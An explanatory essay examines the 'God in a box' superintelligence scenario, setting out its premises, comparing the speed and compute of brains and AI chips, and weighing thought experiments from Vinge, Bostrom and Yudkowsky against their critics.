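# Could One Machine Outthink All of Humanity? The "God in a Box" Scenario and Its Assumptions

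## The claim, its versions and its assumptions

A "God in a box" is an imagined computer system that thinks better than all people put together. The box is the computer. People would send the system questions through a screen or a cable and receive answers that no person, laboratory or government could have worked out. The phrase is a loose popular label, and nobody has established where it began.

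*God in a Box*, a glossary entry from the technology research institute Envisioning, uses the phrase for a superintelligent AI that its makers have deliberately cut off from the outside world. The entry deals mostly with whether they could keep it contained, which assumes a machine that can think far beyond the human level. Whether such a machine is possible is a separate question, about thinking power alone. Critics of the AI industry also use religious language. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) attacks technology leaders for presenting "God-like" superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

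### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He did not think computers were already close. He thought they were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation but had less imagination. To meet his definition, a machine would therefore have to surpass people in imagination too. But the definition compares the machine with only one person at a time, so a machine could meet it and still be less capable than a well-run research institute.

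In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's definition and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence that Good had treated as one. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality running much faster, like a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers, while "strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, running very fast, would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. He thought most speculation about superintelligence considered only the weak kind.

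In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) described a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant field of thought. His 2014 book of the same title defines a superintelligence slightly more loosely, as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program doesn't meet this definition, however well it plays, because chess is only one domain.

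Bostrom's book also defines the thresholds that the God in a box scenario needs. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises them. A machine first matches a representative adult with access to a rich country's information and technology. Some time later it matches the combined intellect of all humanity, which Bostrom calls the "civilization baseline". Beyond that is "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the baseline. Bostrom uses "strong" to describe how far a machine exceeds humanity as a whole, whereas Vinge uses it to describe a kind of mind. Bostrom fixed both human levels at roughly where they stood in 2014, so that people's own progress would not change them.

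A God in a box is a machine that exceeds the civilization baseline. Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence requires much less, since a system could outperform the best human minds in nearly every field and still be less capable than several billion people with their libraries and laboratories. Evidence that a system meets Bostrom's definition would therefore not show that it exceeds the baseline.

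### Three ways to be superintelligent

Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, illustrates them with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but at least hundreds of times faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they vastly outperform any existing group across many general fields. Increasing the world's population by half would not meet Bostrom's threshold for this, nor would a better format for scientific conferences. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better. Bostrom described it as at least as far above people in intelligence as people are above elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees.

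Which form matters depends on the work. In serial work, such as a long calculation, each step depends on the one before. In parallel work, people can take the steps at the same time. Speed helps with both, while extra workers help mainly with parallel work. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one. On this reasoning, a fast enough single mind could do whatever a comparable group could. Groups bring varied knowledge to a problem, but a fast mind could also try one approach after another.

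Quality superintelligence is harder to define. Bostrom suspected that some problems are beyond any number of ordinary minds, because the problems can't be divided into parts that people can solve and check separately. He gave the example of *In Search of Lost Time*, which one recluse wrote and an office building full of hack writers might never match. He also conceded that nobody has experience of minds above the human range. The case for quality superintelligence therefore relies on analogy far more than the case for speed does.

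None of Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence requires a being that gets everything right, although the word "God" suggests one. He imagined an organisation that could run most businesses and invent most technologies but neglected some great danger and collapsed. It would still count as a collective superintelligence.

### Whom the machine has to beat

What it means for a machine to outthink people depends on whom it is compared with. It could be compared with the best single person, as when a chess program plays the world champion. It could also be compared with the best team working on one question, such as a hospital's specialists conferring over a patient whom none of them can diagnose alone. The broadest comparison is with everything that all people can do together, including designing bridges, translating contracts, teaching children to read and checking one another's proofs, all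 at the same time.

A machine could outperform every expert individually without outperforming humanity as a whole. Even the best doctor in the world could not see all the world's patients. Humanity's combined ability depends on how much work people can do, and on how they correct and build on each other's work.

The comparison with all humanity is also awkward because humanity has never worked together on a single question. Its combined thinking is spread across billions of small, separate problems. A machine might surpass it by handling all of those problems better, or by answering one question that people could not answer even if all of them tried. A machine built for the second task might need far less computing power than one built for the first, and advocates of the scenario seldom say which they mean.

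### What counts as one machine

The present debate centres on language models. A model is a large file of numbers that a computer uses to produce replies. Developers adjust these numbers by training the model on large amounts of text and other data until its replies are useful. The model produces text one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word answer takes about 400 tokens. A copy is one running instance of a model, and an operator with enough computers can run many copies from the same file at once. An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. For example, an agent asked to plan and book a holiday may work through hundreds of steps.

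All this makes the phrase "one machine" ambiguous. A thousand copies of a model share one file and one name and look like a single system to users, but each follows its own train of thought until something connects them. If a God in a box came out of present technology, it might well consist of many copies, and its success would then depend on how well they worked together.

### The argument in seven premises

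Set out in full, the case for a machine that outthinks everyone rests on seven premises:

1. Machines can match human thought.
2. Machines can run that thought faster than people can.
3. Machines do not tire.
4. Machines make fewer errors than people.
5. Their operators can enlarge them or copy them.
6. These gains add up to one overall superiority.
7. That superiority holds against all people together.

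The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, defends several of these premises. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that progress will not stop at the human level, because once people have automated a mental task, computers have usually gone on to do it far better, faster and on a larger scale. Its best example is the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. MIRI expects the advantages of computers in speed and memory to carry over to general thought. It adds that engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. Bostrom had pointed out in 2009 that each new copy of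 an AI starts with everything its predecessors knew. His later book lists freedom from fatigue and more reliable components among the machine's advantages.

The Go example shows how fast machines can surpass people in a game with fixed rules and an undisputed winner, but it is weaker support for premise 1, which concerns thought in general. That premise also faces the most sweeping objection, that nobody knows how to build a machine with the full range of human thought, or whether it can be done. Vinge took this objection seriously and named the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as respected defenders of it. He wrote that if they were right, the runaway he predicted might never happen.

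Hardly anyone disputes that computers can run fast. The objection to premise 2 is about how much that speed would help. *Superintelligence 6* reports the technology writer Kevin Kelly's view that faster thought would not speed up progress very much, because progress would soon have to wait for slower processes, or bottlenecks. A drug trial, for example, takes months or years however quickly it was designed. Kelly's objection is compatible with fast machine thought but bears on premise 6, because a mind that must wait for facts from the world gains less from thinking quickly.

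The claims about fatigue and error (premises 3 and 4) are open to practical objections. A computer needs no sleep, but its work on a long task can still get worse as mistakes build up, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake. We can only learn how often these problems occur through experiments.

One objection to premise 5 is that extra minds may add little. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, the commenter Phil Goetz said he had counted significant advances on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists rose by about the same factor. Other commenters replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, which would produce the same figures. Goetz had not published his analysis, and counts like his cannot be used to distinguish crowding among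 scientists from a shortage of easy discoveries. The difference matters because better organisation could cure crowding, but a shortage of easy discoveries would slow any mind, including the machine.

One objection to premise 6 is that intelligence is not one scale, so gains of different kinds cannot necessarily be added together. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster, more accurately and more tirelessly than its owner, but nobody would say it outthinks its owner. MIRI expects weak AIs to show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", though it expects strong ones to fall well outside the human range. Both sides thus expect early systems to have uneven abilities, but they disagree about whether the unevenness will last.

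Premise 7 distinguishes a God in a box from other superintelligences, and it has received the least attention. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. It is also unclear whether the AI that people now use to help them think counts as part of humanity's ability. If it does, the machine must outthink people who have machines nearly as good as itself. Bostrom avoids this problem by fixing the human level at 2014, but this means comparing the machine with humanity as it was then, not as it is now.

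### The forecasts of 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, made the claim in full. NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026) reported that he thought AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and no later than the next, and that it would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" by 2030 or 2031. He gave the rate of AI progress as his reason. That is much more relevant to the earlier date than to the later one, because it doesn't explain how AI that is smarter than each person would become smarter than everyone combined.

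The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published more carefully defined predictions on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than have the world's best human research team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The first milestone compares AI with the best human team and the second with the best individual experts, so neither compares it with all of humanity.

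Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of that below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. METR's estimate is uncertain, since it would not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Still, several other ways of extending recent trends gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028.

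The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the whole line of thought. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) wrote in September that "[w]e have no idea how to create such machines" and that nobody knows whether they are possible. He thinks they are many technical innovations away and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. To the reply that the models will work out the missing steps themselves, he answers that futurists have recycled this idea since the 1960s, and links to Good's paper. His short post does not name the missing innovations, which makes his position hard to test. The forecasters need no such list because they assume that whatever has driven recent progress will continue to drive it, which Newport denies.

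Forecasts show what informed people expect, but they cannot show whether the seven premises hold, and a missed date does not refute any of the premises. Good thought somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that does not weaken his reasoning about machines that design better machines.

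## Comparing brains and computers by speed, size and memory

Two of the seven premises start from measurable physical differences between brains and computers. One is that machines can run human thought faster than people can, and the other is that their operators can enlarge or copy them. Transistors switch far faster than nerve cells fire, and writers on superintelligence often quote this gap, but measuring it is much easier than working out how much of it carries over to thinking.

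### Bostrom's list of advantages

Bostrom's 2014 book lists ten advantages that digital minds should have over biological ones, five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reprints the list on its page *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

The computer's first advantage is speed. Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor takes about 2 billion steps a second (2 GHz), which is ten million times faster. Bostrom reasoned from the slowness of neurons that anything the brain does in under a second can't take much more than a hundred steps in a row, and perhaps takes only a few dozen. The brain compensates by using billions of neurons at once. According to *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on the limits of human thinking, the brain takes up to 100 milliseconds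 to process a complex image. A neuron can fire at most about 20 times in that period.

Signals also travel faster in machines. Axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, whereas processors can communicate optically at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second. Signal speed limits how large a mind can be if its parts must communicate quickly. Bostrom considered a system in which a signal must be able to reach any part and return within 10 milliseconds. At 120 metres a second, a signal covers 60 centimetres in the 5 milliseconds available each way, so a biological brain would have to fit into about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic one could be the size of a dwarf planet. The human brain, at less than 1.5 litres, is far below the biological limit and is more obviously constrained by skull size and energy supply.

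Operators can enlarge a computer by adding hardware, but Bostrom's figures show that size alone is a poor guide to intelligence. The human brain is about three and a half times as large as a chimpanzee's but only a fifth as large as a sperm whale's. Wiring also matters, and adding hardware does not by itself improve it.

Bostrom put the limit of human working memory, the few items a person can keep in mind at once, at four or five chunks. He warned against comparing this directly with a computer's memory, partly because chunks vary in how much data they hold. A chess master may remember a familiar arrangement of eight pieces as one chunk, while a beginner needs eight. He still expected machines to have larger working memories, which might let them immediately grasp relationships that people can only work through laboriously.

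His figure for long-term memory is less secure. He cited an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes an upper bound 500,000 times higher. Multiplying the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, by about 5 bits each gives some 60 terabytes. The two figures could both be right, because the lower one estimates what people have stored and the higher one the most a brain could hold. A cheap phone holds far more than the lower figure but less than the higher one, while a large data centre exceeds both.

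The last group of hardware advantages includes reliability and freedom from fatigue. Transistors make fewer errors than neurons, so a computer needs fewer redundant parts to carry the same information reliably, and microprocessors don't decay after a few decades the way brains do.

Bostrom's list of software advantages includes easy copying, shared memories and shared goals, which all concern groups of machines. It also includes ease of editing. Researchers could add neurons to one area of a simulated brain and see what happened, which they could hardly do in a living one. The most interesting item is new mental "modules". People find seeing easy and geometry hard, although seeing takes far more computation, because the brain has specialised machinery for vision. A machine with equally specialised machinery for engineering or business strategy might find those easy. New modules and larger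 working memory bear most directly on quality superintelligence, while most of the other items would produce a faster mind or more minds.

### The 10,000-times estimate

Bostrom's factor of ten million is a ratio between parts. A more careful attempt to get from parts to minds comes from *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The estimate has four steps:

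1. A transistor can switch on and off about a billion times a second.
2. Suppose that doing the work of one spike (a single firing of a neuron) takes 1,000 switchings in series. The machine can then get through a million spikes a second, one after another.
3. Even the fastest neurons fire only about 100 times a second.
4. A million divided by 100 is 10,000, so the machine thinks 10,000 times faster than a person.

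Only the second step involves a real guess. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that a pulse changes strength through 999 separate interactions along its route, each depending on the one before. They consider this a very generous estimate for the brain, because biological computation tends to run in parallel. Only steps in series slow the machine down, so using hundreds of transistors in parallel for each neuron would make it bigger but not slower.

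They present the result as a point about what physics allows, not a prediction of how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. It leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors that computation would need, but would be surprised if it took well over a thousand switchings in series. They also describe an even simpler machine, in which every neuron is either on or off and fixed circuits determine what happens next, but reject it as too crude to do a brain's work. It also could not learn, because its rules would be built into the wiring.

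The estimated speed-up is inversely proportional to the number of switchings in series assumed per spike. It falls from 1,000 to 100 if each spike takes 100,000 switchings, and to one if it takes ten million. The estimate would have to be 1,000 times too high for the machine to lose its speed advantage altogether, so it supports premise 2 fairly strongly. But it assumes premise 1, because fast transistors help only once somebody knows which circuits to build.

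Speed also limits size. For a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human, Bostrom's 10 milliseconds for a signal's round trip shrink to one microsecond. Light travels 300 metres in that time, so the machine could be at most 150 metres across. At a million times human speed, the limit would be a metre and a half. A machine the size of a dwarf planet could not think this fast as a whole, because signals between its distant parts would take too long.

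### How fast language models work

Current language models run at far less than 10,000 times human speed. To produce one token, a model passes the text through dozens of layers. Each layer involves a large amount of arithmetic that depends on the previous layer's results. The model then adds the token to the text and starts again.

Moving data also takes time. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose file holds a trillion numbers, or 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. For every new token, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips has to read those numbers, which takes nearly a millisecond at the chips' stated speed. Epoch AI then fitted its calculation to 111 test runs of the previous version, Kimi K2.5, and found a further fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per token from communication between chips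 and other overheads.

A 2 GHz processor takes ten million steps in the 5 milliseconds between a neuron's spikes at its peak rate. A language model limited to one token every 5 milliseconds would produce 200 tokens a second, which happens to equal that peak rate. But each token represents far more work than a spike, and that work uses up the processor's ten-million-fold speed advantage. Engineers can recover some speed through speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This can triple the number of tokens produced per second.

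The speed each user gets depends on how many users share a rack. Epoch AI assumed users expect at least 35 tokens a second, or about 1,600 words a minute. The table compares that rate, and the 200 tokens a second that a 5-millisecond delay would allow, with rough everyday rates for people.

| Activity | Person, words a minute | Model at 35 tokens a second | Model at 200 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
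| Speaking | 150 | 10 times faster | 60 times faster |
| Silent reading | 240 | 7 times faster | 38 times faster |
| Typing | 40 | 39 times faster | 225 times faster |

These ratios are for producing text, but many models write out long working, which the user may never see, before they answer. If a hard question needs 10,000 tokens of working, a model producing 35 tokens a second takes nearly five minutes. A specialist who already knows the answer would be faster, but one who needed a week to find it would be far slower. The speed-up factor therefore depends on how many tokens the model needs, which nobody can tell from the hardware.

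A model can read much faster than it writes, because it can process all the tokens of a document in parallel. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, a rack needs about one millisecond of arithmetic to take in 8,000 tokens, or 6,000 words, which a person would need 25 minutes to read. Even if overheads raised the machine's time tenfold, it would be 150,000 times faster than the person. No single speed-up factor therefore describes a machine that can be ten times faster than a person at writing and more than a hundred thousand times faster at reading.

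### Ten bits a second

Words are a rough measure of mental work. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister used a more general measure, the bit, which is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. They surveyed many kinds of human behaviour and found that people act on only about 10 bits a second.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on connecting brains to computers, applies the measure to typing by multiplying the characters typed each second by the information in each character. English is so predictable that a letter in running text carries only about one bit, so a very fast typist who hits ten keys a second produces about 10 bits a second. Pressing a key harder adds no information, because the text stays the same. As *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* recounts, Zheng and Meister averaged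 this rate over tasks such as speaking, reading, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. They compared the result with what the senses take in. One eye has about 6 million cones, the cells that detect colour, and each produces about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion in all. Less than a hundred-millionth of that ends up in what the person does.

The idea that people process information at a low, steady rate is old. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes a 1952 experiment in which the psychologist William Hick asked people to respond to one of several signals. Each doubling of the number of signals lengthened their reaction time by the same amount, which implies that they processed a constant number of bits per second. Paul Fitts later found a roughly constant rate when people reached towards targets of varying difficulty.

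A language model is also well ahead on this measure, but its lead is no larger than before. A token is about four characters, so 35 tokens a second is about 140 characters. At one bit per character, that is about 140 bits a second, or 14 times the human figure.

Zheng and Meister expected their claim to upset people, and others have disputed it, partly over its method. The mathematician Claude Shannon devised the underlying theory for communication channels such as telephone lines, which have a definite maximum rate. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* notes that opinions vary on how well psychologists have applied the theory to people. In the classic experiments, people identified stimuli from a set that the experimenter had fixed in advance, whereas stimuli in ordinary life don't come from a fixed set.

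A more serious problem with using this estimate to compare minds is that it measures only output, not the thinking behind it. Choosing one of 32 legal moves in a chess position conveys at most 5 bits. A grandmaster who thinks for ten minutes therefore produces less than a hundredth of a bit per second, while a beginner who moves after five seconds produces up to one bit per second. By this measure the beginner can be more than a hundred times faster. The 10-bit estimate is good evidence that people express their decisions slowly, and a faster connection between brain and computer might not help much if forming the decision is the slow part. But the estimate does not measure how much thinking people do, so it cannot be used to calculate how far a machine exceeds them.

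### All brains against all AI chips

Another approach is to count the computation behind the behaviour. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single sum or multiplication with two numbers. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of estimating how many operations a second a computer would need to do what a brain does:

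- Count the operations needed to model the brain's own mechanisms.
- Take a part of the brain that computers can already imitate to some extent, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole.
- Use the brain's energy supply and the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit to set an upper limit.
- Work from the rate at which the brain moves information around. Carlsmith discussed this only briefly.

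Carlsmith gave most weight to the first. A crude version assumes 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses, each passing on a few spikes a second, and a couple of operations per spike. That comes to around 10¹⁵ operations a second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. *Artificial Stupidity* cites two other estimates, 10¹⁴ and at most 10¹⁷, both within his range. Carlsmith stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

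Researchers know far more about the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. For most of its estimates, the top of the uncertainty range is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and that 16 million were in operation. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the total sold would reach about 52 million by the end of 2026. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) provides a rough check. It reported that the largest data centres held 12 million H100-equivalents in July, about 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies a total of about 44 million, although the 12 million may include sites still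 under construction.

The world's AI chips are equivalent to roughly 50 million Nvidia H100s. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, so all the chips together can perform about 10²³ operations a second. If each of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people has a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, human brains together perform 8.3 × 10²⁴, about 83 times as many as the chips.

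| Operations a second per brain | All human brains together | Number of brains the chips equal | Which side is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8.3 × 10²² | 10 billion | Chips, by 1.2 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 100 million | People, by 83 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 8.3 × 10²⁶ | 1 million | People, by 8,300 times |
| 10²¹ | 8.3 × 10³⁰ | 100 | People, by 83 million times |

The result depends mainly on which brain estimate is used. At the low end of Carlsmith's plausible range, the chips and humanity are equal to within the uncertainty about chips. At the high end, the chips match only the population of one large city. Better chip data would do little to narrow this range, because the chip estimate is uncertain by a factor of two and the brain estimate by a factor of ten thousand.

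If capacity keeps growing 2.6 times a year, the chips will overtake all human brains in about 2031 on the central estimate and in about 2036 on the high one. The first date happens to fall at the end of the period in which Musk expects AI to be smarter than all of humanity. The chips could overtake brains sooner, because operations per second are not the only thing that matters. Li found that the chips' capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in the same year, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that chips can improve much more at running models than their raw speed suggests. They could also do so later. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027, only a fortieth of the central estimate for all human brains.

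The world's chips are spread across many machines, though. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, one of the largest in the world, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. On the central estimate of a brain's computing power, that equals 1.4 million brains, or one for every 6,000 people. The low estimate of a brain's power gives 140 million brains, and the high estimate gives 14,000.

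Another approach is to compare output directly, which avoids the brain estimate. Epoch AI calculated how much text two recent types of Nvidia chip, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had run Kimi K2.6. They could have produced between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month for each person on earth, depending mostly on how much text the model had to take in with each request. At the speed of ordinary speech, that is between 25 minutes and 19 hours of talk a day. By volume of words, AI was already on roughly the same scale as humanity, though few people would take that to mean it was thinking as much.

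### Why equal arithmetic is not equal thought

Even if the chips matched all human brains in operations per second, they would still need the right software. If an operator replaced the trillion numbers in a model's file with random ones, the chips would perform just as many operations each second but produce gibberish. The output is intelligent because of the particular numbers in the file, which these comparisons leave out. Carlsmith likewise made his estimates conditional on "the right software, which may be very hard to create".

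Finding the right numbers also takes far more computation than using them. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition program that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Unlike an adult brain, a newly installed chip has had no training, but it can load a file of numbers found by training on other chips.

A computer's performance also depends on memory and data transfer, because chips sit idle when they cannot store the data they need or fetch it in time. Carlsmith reports that when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strength of every connection, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step. In Epoch AI's fitted runs, the chips achieved about 65% of their stated computing speed and only 30% of their stated speed at moving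 data, so the total of 10²³ is a theoretical maximum.

These points all favour the human side, but the comparison can also underestimate the machine. Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to match a brain, and a machine that works differently may need much less. A person's brain performs the equivalent of perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, yet a person takes several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper. A pocket calculator does it at once with at most a few thousand operations. If much of what people do could be done with similarly little computation, a machine could outthink humanity with a small fraction of humanity's computing power.

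## What faster thinking can achieve: thought experiments and mathematical limits

A machine that thinks thousands of times faster than a person will not necessarily achieve thousands of times as much. Some problems require so much more computation as they get larger that extra speed hardly helps, and some questions can only be answered by observation or experiment. But nobody has ever spent a century thinking about a single photograph, so we have little idea what such a machine might find in one. Writers on superintelligence have mostly explored the possibilities through stories, and many of their critics have replied with mathematics.

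### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

Vinge's prisoner is locked in his home with only a limited data link to his keepers, and he thinks a million times faster than they do. Vinge was arguing about confinement, but the example also shows how much thinking time speed alone would provide. Two years is about 63 million seconds, so the prisoner has two years to think in about 63 seconds of his keepers' time. During one of their eight-hour shifts, he has more than 900 years.

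At the same speed-up, new information reaches the prisoner very slowly. A keeper who talks at 150 words a minute gets through about 160 words in those two years, or one every four or five days. If the prisoner asks someone to boil a kettle, the three minutes last nearly six years. A laboratory test that takes a day keeps the prisoner waiting for 2,700 years. The prisoner therefore has plenty of time to think but very little new information, which would hinder work in chemistry more than in mathematics. The million-fold speed-up was only Vinge's supposition. At the 10,000-fold speed-up that Yudkowsky and Soares estimated, two years of thought would take an hour and three quarters.

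Vinge expected such a mind to "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". At a million times human speed, three weeks would be about 57,000 years for the mind. Vinge didn't explain the prediction, but later in the essay he wrote that a mind whose capacity never grows would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. Three thousand years at that speed take 26 hours, so on that reasoning the machine might start repeating itself within days. An operator could restart it from a saved copy, but the copy wouldn't know what the first one had worked out unless the first had left notes.

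Another limit is that more time helps only with problems a mind could eventually solve. A dog sped up a million times would have a thousand years to think in less than nine hours, but Vinge doubted that a fast dog would reach human insight. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a similar point in *Complexity no Bar to AI* about an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. The ant could perhaps work out human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant.

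It is unclear whether human minds have a limit like the dog's. People went from stone tools to spacecraft with much the same brains, which suggests that a human-quality mind can achieve a great deal if it has enough time. But that progress took large numbers of people trying things out, and the prisoner is alone and cannot experiment.

### *That Alien Message*

Vinge's prisoner has hardly any data. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a short story, argues that a fast and careful mind might not need much. In the story, the average person is as clever as someone with an IQ of 140 today. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one every second, and each change gives one bit. The changes stop after a month and a half, for a total of 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte.

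Almost everyone on Earth works on the pattern. Within hours they notice that it nearly repeats, which suggests a grid. After years of study they are left with two theories, that the grid is a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space or that it is the output of a simple computer program. Ten years later a second grid arrives and rules out the program. The third shows how the objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected. The whole exchange lasts three days for the senders, who turn out to be slow-witted beings, and half a billion years on Earth, which makes the people of the story about 60 billion times faster.

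Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his data. He claimed that by the third frame of a falling apple, a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as one hypothesis, though perhaps not the favourite. He accepted that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data, since each additional bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But even within that limit, twenty well-chosen bits can pick out one possibility from a million, and a single photograph contains millions of bits.

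The story doesn't show what speed alone can achieve, because its people are also cleverer than we are and there are billions of them. They combine all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence.

The most thorough reply comes from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. He accepted that a superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few frames. It might work out that objects exist, have three dimensions and accelerate. After that, each frame adds less, and the twenty-first adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

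More frames would not help much, because falling apples are poor evidence about gravity. Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but two apples dropped side by side do not visibly move together. The pull between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton, which would move each one by about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. The superintelligence could explain the fall more simply by supposing that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, because Newton's law would require an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, far outside the picture.

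General relativity would be even harder to confirm. Astronomers tested it by measuring how far the sun bends passing starlight, about a two-thousandth of a degree, which required a solar eclipse. titotal also illustrated his essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics with no Newtonian gravity in the code.

Defenders of Yudkowsky have replied that the laws of physics are short, perhaps under a kilobyte of computer code, so a mind that tried every short program would find them. But the program it needs must also account for the camera, the planet and the apple tree, which are much more complicated than the laws. I think titotal is right about deduction.

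Nobody could learn from a few frames of video that general relativity is true. Yudkowsky claims only that it would be somewhere on the list of possible theories. That is harder to dismiss, because Einstein started from the thought that someone in a closed lift cannot tell gravity from steady acceleration. But a list of untested theories is much less useful than knowing which one is right.

Stories like these can show that there is no contradiction in the idea of a mind that lives two years in a minute, or one that learns far more from a picture than people do. But because the author chooses the facts, a story can't establish how likely such a mind is or how much it would achieve. Yudkowsky decided that the message would have a pattern that people could find, and titotal decided that the apple would be a fake.

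### Machines that look for laws

Several research groups have tested whether present-day AI can infer the laws behind data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, of the same general type as a language model, on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict a planet's next position almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five different samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. The model did not find Newton's law of gravitation, even though it had 20 billion tokens of data, vastly more than Newton had.

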